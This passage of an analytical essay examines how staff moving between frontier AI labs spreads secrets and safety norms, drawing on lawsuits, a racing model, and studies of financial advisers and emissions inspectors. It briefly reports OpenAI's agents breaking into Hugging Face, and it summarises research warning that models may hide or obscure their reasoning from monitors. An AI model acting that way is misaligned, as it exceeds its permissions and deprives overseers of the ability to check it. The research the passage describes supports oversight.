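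Aschenbrenner expects secrets to last longer as the labs publish less. He also thinks labs can protect them, since perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need to know exactly how to carry out a given breakthrough. Traders at some quantitative trading firms have told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could destroy their firm's advantage, yet those firms keep their secrets.

A lab can also stay ahead by steadily developing new secrets, even if each one is useful for only a few months. Someone who leaves knows only the current secrets, and most of those would have lost their value by the end of a garden leave as long as DeepMind's. Their tacit knowledge would last longer, because knowing how to run large experiments is still useful after any particular result is out of date.

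### Was it the recruit?

When a lab brings out a technique similar to one a rival released a few months earlier, outsiders usually can't tell how its researchers got there, although each possible route leaves different traces. They may have hired someone who knew the technique, worked it out themselves, read a paper, or trained their model on the outputs of the rival's model, which AI researchers call distillation.

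| Route | Sign to look for | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Job move | The technique appears soon after someone arrives, with odd details in common | The lab hired that person for a project already under way |
| Independent discovery | Dated experiments from before the rival's release | A rumour that the idea works, which tells researchers where to look |
| Published work | Many labs adopt the technique at about the same time | Several labs hiring from the same team |
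| Distillation | Heavy use of the rival's service, and similar phrasing or mistakes | Both models learned from the same web pages |

Outsiders can see few of these signs. They can often infer a general approach from a model's behaviour, such as long reasoning before an answer, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. Job moves probably matter most for spreading such tricks, for which the public evidence is weakest.

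DeepSeek caught up with its American rivals without hiring many of their people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute its success at least partly to new methods, including distillation from reasoning models. That success also cost more than it first appeared to. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, but this left out earlier research, and analysts have estimated the company's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion.

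Meta's models, by contrast, still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic more than a year after its recruiting drive. Nobody knows how Meta would have done without the new staff, but hiring a few dozen researchers from the leading labs is evidently not enough to catch up with them.

People inside a lab could settle many of these questions by checking its records to see whether a team began work on a technique before or after the recruit arrived. Outsiders would normally see those records only if a court ordered the lab to hand them over.

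### What the courts allow

In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, claiming that he had admitted stealing secrets about Grok to take to OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had poached its staff and encouraged them to steal confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI try again, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI.

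xAI filed an amended complaint in March. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Lin dismissed it on 15 June, this time without leave to amend. She found that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Otherwise, she wrote, employers might be liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

Lin decided only that xAI's allegations against OpenAI, even if true, were not enough to make a case. She did not rule on whether anyone took anything, or on what Li himself may have done, which is the subject of xAI's separate lawsuit.

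Her reasoning also leaves room for gossip. If OpenAI's recruiters can ask a candidate how she trained a model at her last lab, they can presumably also ask how that lab tested it. The candidate's duty of confidence still limits her answer, but asking is a normal part of hiring.

On 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu (Herrera, 2026, *Apple accuses OpenAI, and former design star Jony Ive’s io Products firm*). Apple accuses Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, of encouraging job candidates to share Apple's secrets and bring its parts to interviews. The complaint describes "show and tell" sessions with items such as batteries and main circuit boards, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit*. It also alleges that Liu kept an Apple laptop and downloaded dozens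 of files after he left.

Apple wants damages, the return of its information and an order to stop the alleged theft. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets. Apple's claims concern devices, not AI models, and no court had tested them when JURIST reported on them in July.

Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026) that hiring hundreds of Apple's staff is not illegal in California, but that if those hires took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them, "that is a problem for OpenAI".

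An idea that someone remembers can be a trade secret too, but it is much harder to prove that they used it. The economist Kenneth Arrow observed in 1962, in a passage that Singh and Agrawal quote, that the law can only partly stop information from spreading because it is so hard to distinguish one piece of information from others like it. Some American courts tried to get around this problem with the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, under which they assume that a person can't help using old secrets in a similar new job. Gilson warned in 1999 that this could turn trade secret law into a non-compete imposed by judges. Lin's rulings lean the other way, since she did not treat a move to a direct competitor as evidence of wrongdoing.

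So the law protects files and parts reasonably well but is poor at protecting what people remember. It backs the norm against inducing recruits to bring secrets only where the inducement is fairly blatant.

### What a careful leader loses

Whether the spread of know-how makes AI more dangerous depends partly on what the leading lab would do with a longer lead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would give the leader a reasonable margin to get safety right, while one or two months would leave none. He is writing about the United States and China, but the reasoning applies to companies too. A lab that is a year ahead can spend three months testing whether its model helps with biological weapons and still launch first. It can't do both if a rival has hired enough of its staff to be one month behind.

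Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman formalized a similar argument in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI system, and only the first to finish gets to use it. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its system avoids disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e, also between 0 and 1, is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

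Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader, with safety level s, is ahead of its nearest rival by Δ. To overtake, the rival must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also roughly its payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. It will therefore overtake whenever s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which means whenever s is greater than Δ/e. To stay ahead, the leader must keep s at or below Δ/e. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, its safety level is 0.5. If job moves cut the lead in half, the safety level falls to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

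Friendships between labs might offset this, because people with close friends at a rival lab may mind less if it wins. In the example, the leader could go back to a safety level of 0.5 if enmity also halved, to 0.4. In this model, ties that leak know-how do no harm if they reduce hostility in the same proportion. But executives decide launch dates, and the history of Musk, Altman and the Amodeis suggests that having worked together doesn't make them less hostile.

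Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. In their model, each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, and a higher maximum makes capability matter more relative to cutting corners. Solving the model for two teams with an enmity of 0.8 gives the following chances of disaster.

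| What each team knows | Maximum capability of 1 | Maximum capability of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own capability | 38% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 12% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 59% | 24% |

Risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own capability, but real labs do, so the last two rows matter most. When skill counts for a lot, learning a rival's capability doubles the risk, because teams that would have been careful discover that they are in a close race. When skill counts for less, learning this lowers the risk slightly, because a team that finds it is well ahead can take more precautions. In practice, gossip may not change much, because quick releases already show labs roughly how capable their rivals are.

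More teams also make the race more dangerous. If the teams know nothing about capabilities, each one's safety level is the maximum capability divided by ne, where n is the number of teams, up to a limit of 1. Doubling the number of teams can halve the safety level. California's law helps increase the number of teams by letting people leave a lab and start a competitor straight away.

### Why faster spread could still help

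The racing model assumes that the winner takes everything, and leaks make that less likely. If rivals can copy a breakthrough within two months, finishing first is worth less, and a lab has less reason to shorten its tests to get there first. Diffusion would then reduce both the lead and the enmity in the model, though nobody has measured which falls faster.

Leaks also make it harder to race in secret. Shlegeris worries about a lab that pulls far ahead and keeps its best models to itself. A lab would struggle to do that if its researchers could join a competitor the next month and bring what they had learned.

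A long lead is also useful for safety only if the leader is careful, and the next lab to pull ahead could be one with a failing grade in the *AI Safety Index*. When several companies have similar models, no single company can dictate terms to customers or governments, and one lab's bad judgement has less effect on how the technology develops. But if several labs have dangerous models, there are also several chances of a serious accident.

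Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no side on whether the spread of insights is good for society overall, which they call highly contested. They think the answer depends on the insight, since a technique that improves medical reasoning is very different from one that makes weapons easier to build. They give special attention to cheap methods for improving a finished model, because a small group could apply them to models that anyone can download.

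Safety methods spread by the same routes as capabilities. When Jan Leike moved to Anthropic, he took years of experience in training models from human preferences. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use this method as an example of an insight worth stealing. A lab that had it before publication could have made every later model easier to use as well as better behaved. Researchers can't easily share this kind of safety work without helping rivals build better products, so the steelmakers' rule of trading whatever isn't vital is little help to them.

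Attempts to stop leaks could also stop gossip about labs' conduct. At level 2 of the five security levels in RAND's report, labs would share sensitive research only with teams that need it and would protect whistleblowers, which shouldn't prevent much talk about conduct. At level 4, staff would have to report their relationships, follow strict travel rules and work remotely only from approved places, and the lab would review what they published. An evaluator under those rules would find it hard to tell a friend at another lab that a test had been shortened. Labs could try to guard technical methods closely while leaving staff free to say whether their employer kept its promises. After the firings of October 2026, OpenAI's staff can't be confident that their employer allows this.

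## Do people who change labs keep their commitments to safety norms?

People who change labs probably keep their commitments to safety norms only in part. Nobody has measured whether AI researchers still follow their old lab's safety norms after they move. Studies of financial advisers and car inspectors suggest that people keep some of their own standards wherever they work, but also adjust to the place they join. Some researchers change labs because they take a norm more seriously than their managers do.

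### Three possibilities

An evaluator who moves from a lab that always completes its promised tests to one that often shortens them might keep the old norm and object when her new manager cuts the schedule. She might instead adopt her new colleagues' habits and stop objecting within a few months. Or, if this is her third lab in four years, she might see every safety framework as her current employer's paperwork and care about none of them.

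If people keep a lab's safety norms when they leave, a lab that hires from a stricter rival should become stricter, and colleagues should behave differently depending on where they used to work. If people instead adopt the norms of their new lab, their previous employer should soon make little difference, and job moves should neither spread norms nor destroy them. If moving often weakens people's commitment to any norms, frequent movers should follow safety norms less closely than people who stayed, whichever labs they worked for.

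These predictions are hard to test because people choose their employers. An evaluator who cares about testing will look for a lab that tests. If she behaves well there, her colleagues may not be the reason.

### When financial firms merge

Mergers avoid this problem because they give people new colleagues they didn't choose. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) used mergers between American financial advisory firms to test whether misconduct spreads between advisers.

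Suppose two firms with offices in Boston and Chicago merge and combine their offices in each city. The buyer's Boston office has a history of misconduct but its Chicago office doesn't, so the other firm's Boston advisers now work beside past offenders and its Chicago advisers don't. Both groups shared an employer before and after the merger, so the firm's policies and its reasons for merging can't explain a difference between them.

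The working paper by Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015) covers 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011 and compares the three years before each merger with the three years after. In the published version, advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if they met a new co-worker with a history of it. Among advisers with no recent offence, about 1.7% committed one in the three years after a merger, so a 37% increase on that rate would be roughly 0.6 percentage points. Small effects can add up, though. *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*, an article for managers by Dimmock and Gerken (2018), estimates that each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases among co-workers. It counts a case only if the adviser paid a settlement of at least $10,000 or lost an arbitration.

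Dimmock and colleagues tested whether the result could be due to chance by randomly assigning advisers to branches of their merged firm and repeating the analysis 5,000 times. The actual estimate was more than seven standard deviations above the average of the random ones. The result also held when they left out supervisors, so lax supervision doesn't seem to explain it.

These findings support the idea that people adopt the norms around them, but they also show that people bring their own with them. Of the advisers who had committed fraud in the three years before a merger, 15.2% did so again in the three years after it, about nine times the rate for other advisers. Some of their new colleagues picked up the habit.

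Dimmock and Gerken say that honest employees rarely improve dishonest ones. If that were true of AI labs, mixing staff would mostly lower standards. But they compared financial advisers who met past offenders with advisers who met people with clean records, so good influence from the people with clean records could explain part of the gap in misconduct.

Finance and AI research both pay well and are competitive, and outsiders struggle to judge the quality of the work in either. The misconduct is very different, though. A financial adviser usually cheats a particular client, who can complain, and a regulator keeps the record. A lab's staff usually share the decision to shorten a safety test, and the promise it breaks is often vague. A researcher therefore has fewer chances to break a rule alone, but can more easily agree with colleagues that nobody has broken one.

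Researchers also tend to join a new lab alone or in small groups. In the mergers, advisers from the larger branch seemed to influence those from the smaller branch more than the reverse, although the statistical evidence for this was fairly weak. If the same is true of AI labs, one careful evaluator who joins a company of several thousand people is more likely to change her own habits than the company's.

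### Inspectors who change garages

Pierce and Snyder (2008), in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, studied mechanics who had chosen their new workplaces, using more than three million vehicle emissions tests from a northern American state in 2003 and 2004. A mechanic can make almost any car pass with temporary adjustments, and customers tend to return to a garage that passes their cars. A garage whose pass rate is unusually high for the kinds of cars it tests is therefore probably cheating.

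Pierce and Snyder followed 1,104 vehicle inspectors who worked at more than one garage. They measured each garage's leniency by its other inspectors' results, adjusted for the cars' age, model and mileage. When an inspector moved to a garage with a pass rate 10 points higher, her pass rate rose by about 1.8 points. Inspectors adopted some of the habits of their new workplace, but most of the difference between inspectors stayed with them when they moved. This is not quite the same as keeping the old employer's norms, since an inspector who was strict at both garages may simply be a strict person.

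The shift was about 40% of the gap at large garages and 12% at small ones, which makes it more likely that frontier labs influence their recruits. It appeared almost at once and showed no sign of growing over time. Pierce and Snyder take this as evidence that the garages mainly changed what inspectors did and left their beliefs about right and wrong much the same. If so, a researcher who goes along with shortened tests at one lab may be willing to run full ones at the next.

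The evidence doesn't prove that the garages caused the change, because inspectors may have chosen workplaces that suited them. It also can't separate the effects of pay, formal rules and co-workers.

Their data allow a rough check of the third possibility. Inspectors with several employers passed 93.3% of cars on average, compared with 93.5% for all inspectors. These figures aren't adjusted for differences in the cars tested, and most of the inspectors who moved had only two jobs in two years, so the figures are weak evidence about someone who changes lab every year. But there is no sign in them that people who work for several employers care less about the rules.

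Staying in one job isn't proof of good conduct either. In a later study of several thousand inspectors, Pierce and Snyder found that those who cheated stayed longer in their jobs, as did those at garages that cheated. So Anthropic's high retention rate isn't enough to show that its staff are attached to its safety norms.

Competition can also weaken a norm without anyone changing jobs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, which uses 28 million emissions tests from more than 11,000 garages, reports that garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Pressure from rivals could explain the labs' retreat from their promises to pause at least as well as staff no longer caring could.

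### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a draft Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three are based on the idea that a lab should decide in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and what safeguards each would require.

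There is little sign that staff who left Anthropic took this idea to the other two labs. More researchers were moving from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. According to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*, the first leader of OpenAI's Preparedness team was Aleksander Madry, who came from MIT.

Outside evaluators are a more likely route for norms to spread between labs. The group that became METR had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic by the spring of 2023. It advised Anthropic on its safety policy, then publicly urged other labs to write similar ones. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI, so someone who changed jobs did help spread the norm, but she did it from a non-profit that could talk to several labs at once.

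Governments also pushed companies to publish safety policies. Britain asked them to do so before the international summit it hosted in November 2023. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit, where sixteen companies promised to have one. Those companies included Samsung and China's Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, which are well outside Berkeley's social circles. Personal ties may explain why the first few frameworks look so alike, but they can't explain why companies like these signed up.

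A lab can copy a framework without accepting the norm behind it. In a letter to his old colleagues, former Anthropic researcher Shaya Zarkesh argued that Anthropic's example may do little to change rival labs unless the labs trust and cooperate with each other, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*. If he is right, friendships between staff could matter more for getting labs to keep their frameworks than to write them.

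The newer practice of letting outside evaluators work inside a lab also seems to be spreading between rivals that work with the same evaluator. In autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices and systems, though it told employees not to share model architectures. About a week later, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems from inside the company. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, adds that METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

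### From Anthropic to OpenAI's Preparedness team

Dylan Scandinaro's move from Anthropic to OpenAI is the clearest recent test of whether one person can carry a norm between labs. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that he worked on AI safety at Anthropic until February 2026, when OpenAI hired him as its head of Preparedness. Sam Altman promised to work with him on "the changes we will need across our entire company". It would be hard to say which lab's norms he was carrying. According to Mint, he had spent less than a year at Anthropic, after nearly three at Google DeepMind as a product manager working on data for Gemini.

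In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had broken up the Preparedness team at the end of that month and divided its work by subject among existing teams. OpenAI denies this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The statement doesn't mention Scandinaro. Both sides seem to agree that senior staff in different teams now look after different risks. If so, he probably has less overall say than his job title suggested in February.

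OpenAI tightened its safeguards in August. It announced stricter monitoring, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing required at about 20%. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the new measures to the attack and to early signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking skills. Scandinaro may have helped design them. But he had worked at OpenAI for about five months before the attack, and its executives were still telling worried staff that testing had to go ahead quickly.

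The influence of people who moved to a lab that already had strong norms is even harder to trace. Jan Leike joined Anthropic to help lead alignment research eight months after it published its safety framework. He may have improved the research a great deal without changing what the company considered acceptable.

### Whom were the 747 loyal to?

On Monday 20 November 2023, three days after OpenAI's board removed Altman, staff began signing a letter in which they threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, which prints the letter, reported nearly 500 names. By the end of the day the letter had 747 names, and OpenAI had 770 employees, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the Associated Press could not confirm that every name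 belonged to an employee.

The board was supposed to hold Altman to OpenAI's charitable mission, and 97% of the staff sided with him against it. This looks like strong evidence that AI researchers follow a leader and not a set of rules, but some people who signed the staff letter could sincerely have thought that they were defending the mission. In the letter, they accused the board of lacking "care for our mission and employees" and complained that it had told executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission".

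Signing also required little sacrifice, because Microsoft's job offers let staff leave together and keep their work, their colleagues and their chief executive. Many also had valuable shares to protect. Once hundreds of colleagues had signed, anyone who refused would have stood out. We therefore can't tell from the letter which loyalty mattered most, because nearly all of them gave staff a reason to sign.

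Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati and Lilian Weng all signed the November 2023 letter calling for Altman's reinstatement, and all three had left OpenAI by the end of 2024, so they didn't sign out of a lasting attachment to him. People can be loyal to at least four different things, and each loyalty would lead them to leave a lab at a different time.

| Loyal to | When the person leaves | What happens to the safety norm |
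|---|---|---|
| The lab | Rarely | The person follows the lab's current rules, even if managers have weakened them |
| Colleagues | When the team leaves | The team takes its habits along, good or bad |
| A leader | When the leader goes | It depends on the leader |
| The norm | When managers break it or drop it | The old lab loses a defender and another organisation may gain one |

Loyalty to colleagues may be the most useful of these for carrying a norm to a new lab. Five evaluators who join a careless lab together can keep working as they did before, while one who joins alone has nobody to back her up. The mergers suggest that group size matters, and AI researchers do sometimes move in groups, as the AlphaFold team did. But a team used to cutting corners can keep its habits just as easily.

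Staff who are loyal to a safety norm can look disloyal to their employer. OpenAI suspected the three safety researchers it fired in autumn 2026 of leaking details of its model designs to an outside researcher. Its security officers examined the researchers' phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal. The researchers say they had been warning colleagues about possible new designs that would make AI systems harder to understand and control. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information.

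OpenAI's research leaders say that they also want frontier models to remain open to monitoring, and that this needs a commitment from the whole industry. Both sides therefore claim to support the norm, but they disagree about how far an employee may go in pursuing it outside the company. A researcher who puts the norm first will sometimes disclose her employer's confidential information, and an employer that punishes this will be left with staff who put the company first.

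### Small breaches that become normal

Norms can weaken inside a lab even if nobody leaves. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Engineers had found that hot gas eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on earlier flights, but the damage seemed more acceptable each time a shuttle returned safely. The night before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued against flying in the cold, and managers overruled them.

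Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI labs are drifting in the same way. They draw on *Challenger*, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and describe four causes:

- Pressure to launch on time puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to wait.
- Each release that goes well makes people more confident about the next, even if they were only lucky.
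- People who know about a problem work in a different part of the company from those who could act on it.
- Outside inspectors come to depend on the companies they inspect. Boeing's own employees, for example, did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf.

This can happen without anyone being greedy or dishonest. In the example of the shortened test, the lab might cut two days because the previous model turned out to be safe. If nothing goes wrong, the shorter test becomes the standard one, and an evaluator who asks for the two days back has to explain why.

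On this account, a newcomer might help, because she still remembers the longer test and finds the short one strange. But she may adjust within weeks, as the inspectors did, so she would have to object early. Staff moves also remove people who remember why the lab wanted the longer test. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Barkett and colleagues admit they have no direct proof of whether labs that revise their frameworks and lose safety researchers are getting careless or learning. They suggest checking what happens just before each revision. If a lab is learning, they expect it to change its rules after it discovers something new about safety, and mostly to make them more precise or stricter. If it is getting careless, they expect it to loosen its rules after a rival acts.

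OpenAI's recent record on this test is mixed. It began rewriting its Preparedness Framework after the attack on Hugging Face and the warning signs about Astra, which looks like learning. But according to Constantin's summary of the Financial Times report, the company described its reorganisation of the Preparedness work as streamlining before it goes public. If that is accurate, within a few weeks OpenAI made one change because of a safety failure and another for commercial reasons.

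Barkett and colleagues also want to study what departing staff say, and mention Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, all formerly of OpenAI. Several accounts from former lab staff describe standards slipping while nothing visibly went wrong. They may exaggerate, but they can compare how the lab was when they joined with how it was when they left, and staff who stay rarely describe such changes in public.

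### Are movers mercenaries?

Researchers who change labs for money seem unlikely to defend anyone's safety norms. Dario Amodei reportedly has this worry about some of Anthropic's newer recruits, though Axios attributes it to a single unnamed source. The company's growth gives him good reason to worry even if every recruit arrives willing to learn. At the 152% annual growth that Zeki Data estimated, people hired in the past twelve months would make up about three in five of Anthropic's researchers and engineers. In the mergers, the larger group seemed to have more influence.

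A researcher who changes labs for more money can still keep safety norms, for example by refusing to sign off on an unfinished test. She may even find it easier to refuse, because she knows another lab would hire her if her manager took it badly. An evaluator with no other job prospects has much more reason to sign. If labs could stop their staff from leaving, employees would become more obedient, but probably no more principled.

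Staff moves also penalize a lab for dropping its promises, though the penalty can be small. After OpenAI moved Madry to other work and more of the Preparedness staff left, it advertised for a new head at $550,000 a year plus shares, and hired one from Anthropic. OpenAI thus found a replacement in the same job market that had let dissenters leave.

Ordinary job moves can also hide resignations on principle. Suppose 5 in every 100 researchers resign because their lab has dropped a promise. On the earlier estimates, yearly departures would rise from about 7 to 12 in every 100 at Anthropic, which would be easy to notice. At OpenAI they would rise from about 21 to 26, which could be mistaken for a year of high ordinary turnover.

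People who leave over a norm can avoid this by explaining why. Jacob Coxon did so when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left soon afterwards and wrote in The Atlantic that labs should be run like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

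Most people who leave a lab won't write an article about it, but labs could still make departures informative by publishing how many safety staff leave each year and where they go. If half of a lab's evaluators left for one rival in the months after the lab rewrote its safety framework, outsiders would have a good idea of what those evaluators thought of the new version.

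## Can ties across labs produce joint action?

Staff of rival labs can act together without anyone resigning. Since 2024 they have signed joint letters, written a joint paper and tested each other's models, and in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made matching promises. These cases are good evidence that researchers at competing labs share views and can organise, but much weaker evidence that they can make a lab follow a norm. Some of the appeals went to the labs and the largest went to the US government, but none included a penalty for a lab that broke its promises.

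### Thirteen signatures in 2024

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. As Whistleblower Network News notes, they wrote it after the press revealed the agreements that stopped former OpenAI staff from criticising the company.

The signatories wanted the labs to accept four principles. A lab would not ban or punish criticism about risks. It would give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body. It would let them raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets. And it would not retaliate against anyone who disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

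Of the five signatories who still worked at a lab, four, all at OpenAI, withheld their names. Only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed publicly. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, but they had no lab employer to fear.

OpenAI could point to an anonymous hotline and a new safety committee that included Sam Altman, according to The Decoder. California legislators later went further with SB 53, though it lacks the protection the signatories wanted for people who go to the press when everything else has failed. It is hard to say how much the letter contributed to the law.

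The signatories also accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily. OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired in October 2026 disagree about roughly that point, and the letter gives no way to decide who is right.

### A joint paper on readable reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a person or another AI system can read it and look for signs of bad behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper by about 40 researchers, argued for keeping this possible. The researchers included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, METR, Redwood Research and the British government's AI Security Institute.

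The researchers warned that labs could accidentally lose the ability to follow their models' reasoning. Heavier use of reinforcement learning might push a model towards a shorthand that people can't follow. Training a model to write reasoning that looks good might teach it to leave out what looks bad. Models with new designs might reason without words. They asked labs to measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and take them into account when deciding how to train and release models.

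Personal ties are easier to see here than in the other cases. Nanda and Daniel Kokotajlo had both signed the 2024 letter. Other authors included METR founder Beth Barnes, Redwood's Buck Shlegeris and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, most of whom have known one another for years through the safety community. The lead authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked outside the big labs at the time and later joined OpenAI.

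Balesni's work there on keeping AI systems open to monitoring involved several companies, so the network had someone inside a leading lab promoting the paper's main idea. OpenAI later fired both men and a third safety researcher, although its research leaders say they still want models to remain open to monitoring. The position paper doesn't show whether they mean it, because its authors wrote as individuals and no lab promised anything.

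### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

On 27 August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published results from their own safety tests of the other's public models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, they looked for problems such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), helping people do harm, and abilities that could undermine oversight. Both labs relaxed some of their models' usual safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

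Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as its own or better. It was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which sometimes helped with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but less good at resisting jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. Models from both companies were sometimes sycophantic.

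This is the only one of the joint actions in which rivals produced evidence about each other that others could check. Anthropic published a finding favorable to its competitor. DeepMind, by contrast, had reportedly held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

The companies gave a practical reason for working together. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic said no single team could explore all the useful ways of designing such tests. This fits the steel engineers' rule of trading know-how that isn't vital to the firm, since few customers choose a chatbot for its maker's deception tests. Both companies could see the advantage without their staff being friends, although friendships may have made the work easier to arrange.

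The exercise put little pressure on either lab. The models were already on the market, so a bad result couldn't delay a launch. The labs also knew they would publish results about each other's models, which encourages tact. The tests covered how models behaved, so they couldn't show whether either company had kept the promises in its safety framework.

### Staff who backed a rival against the Pentagon

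In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military uses of Claude, including surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to replace it. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting limits like Anthropic's, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

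The signatories accused officials of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote. They used the letter to pass this information between the staff of rival companies, as gossip might, but in public and with hundreds of signatures.

Whether ties across labs can produce joint action depends on what a lab wants. Suppose two labs are each offered a contract that both would rather nobody took. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both refuse and 1 if both accept. A lab that refuses while the other accepts gets 0. Let p be the chance that the other lab refuses.

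Suppose that taking the contract alone is worth 2, because the lab also suffers from what it helped start. If p is the chance that the other lab refuses, refusing is worth 3p on average and accepting is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The lab should refuse if p is above one half, so a letter that raises p from 0.3 to 0.7 changes its decision. But if taking the contract alone is worth 4, accepting is worth 1 + 3p, which is always more than 3p. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and learning what the other lab plans to do doesn't change the decision.

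OpenAI knew Anthropic's position, because Anthropic had refused in public, and it took a military contract anyway. Its executives may have thought their own terms were acceptable, but the episode suggests that they saw the situation as closer to the second game, even if many of their staff felt differently. OpenAI amended the terms on surveillance within days, after ChatGPT uninstalls jumped. The letter may also have helped, though customers probably worried the company more.

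### More than 1,100 names for "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. By that evening it had 1,134 signatures, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). All the signatories worked at companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Thinking Machines.

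Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported the higher total a day later, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Even if every signatory worked in research or engineering at the ten companies Zeki Data examined, they would make up only about 6% of the researchers and engineers there. That is still a very large number for a letter about slowing down an industry that pays its signatories so well.

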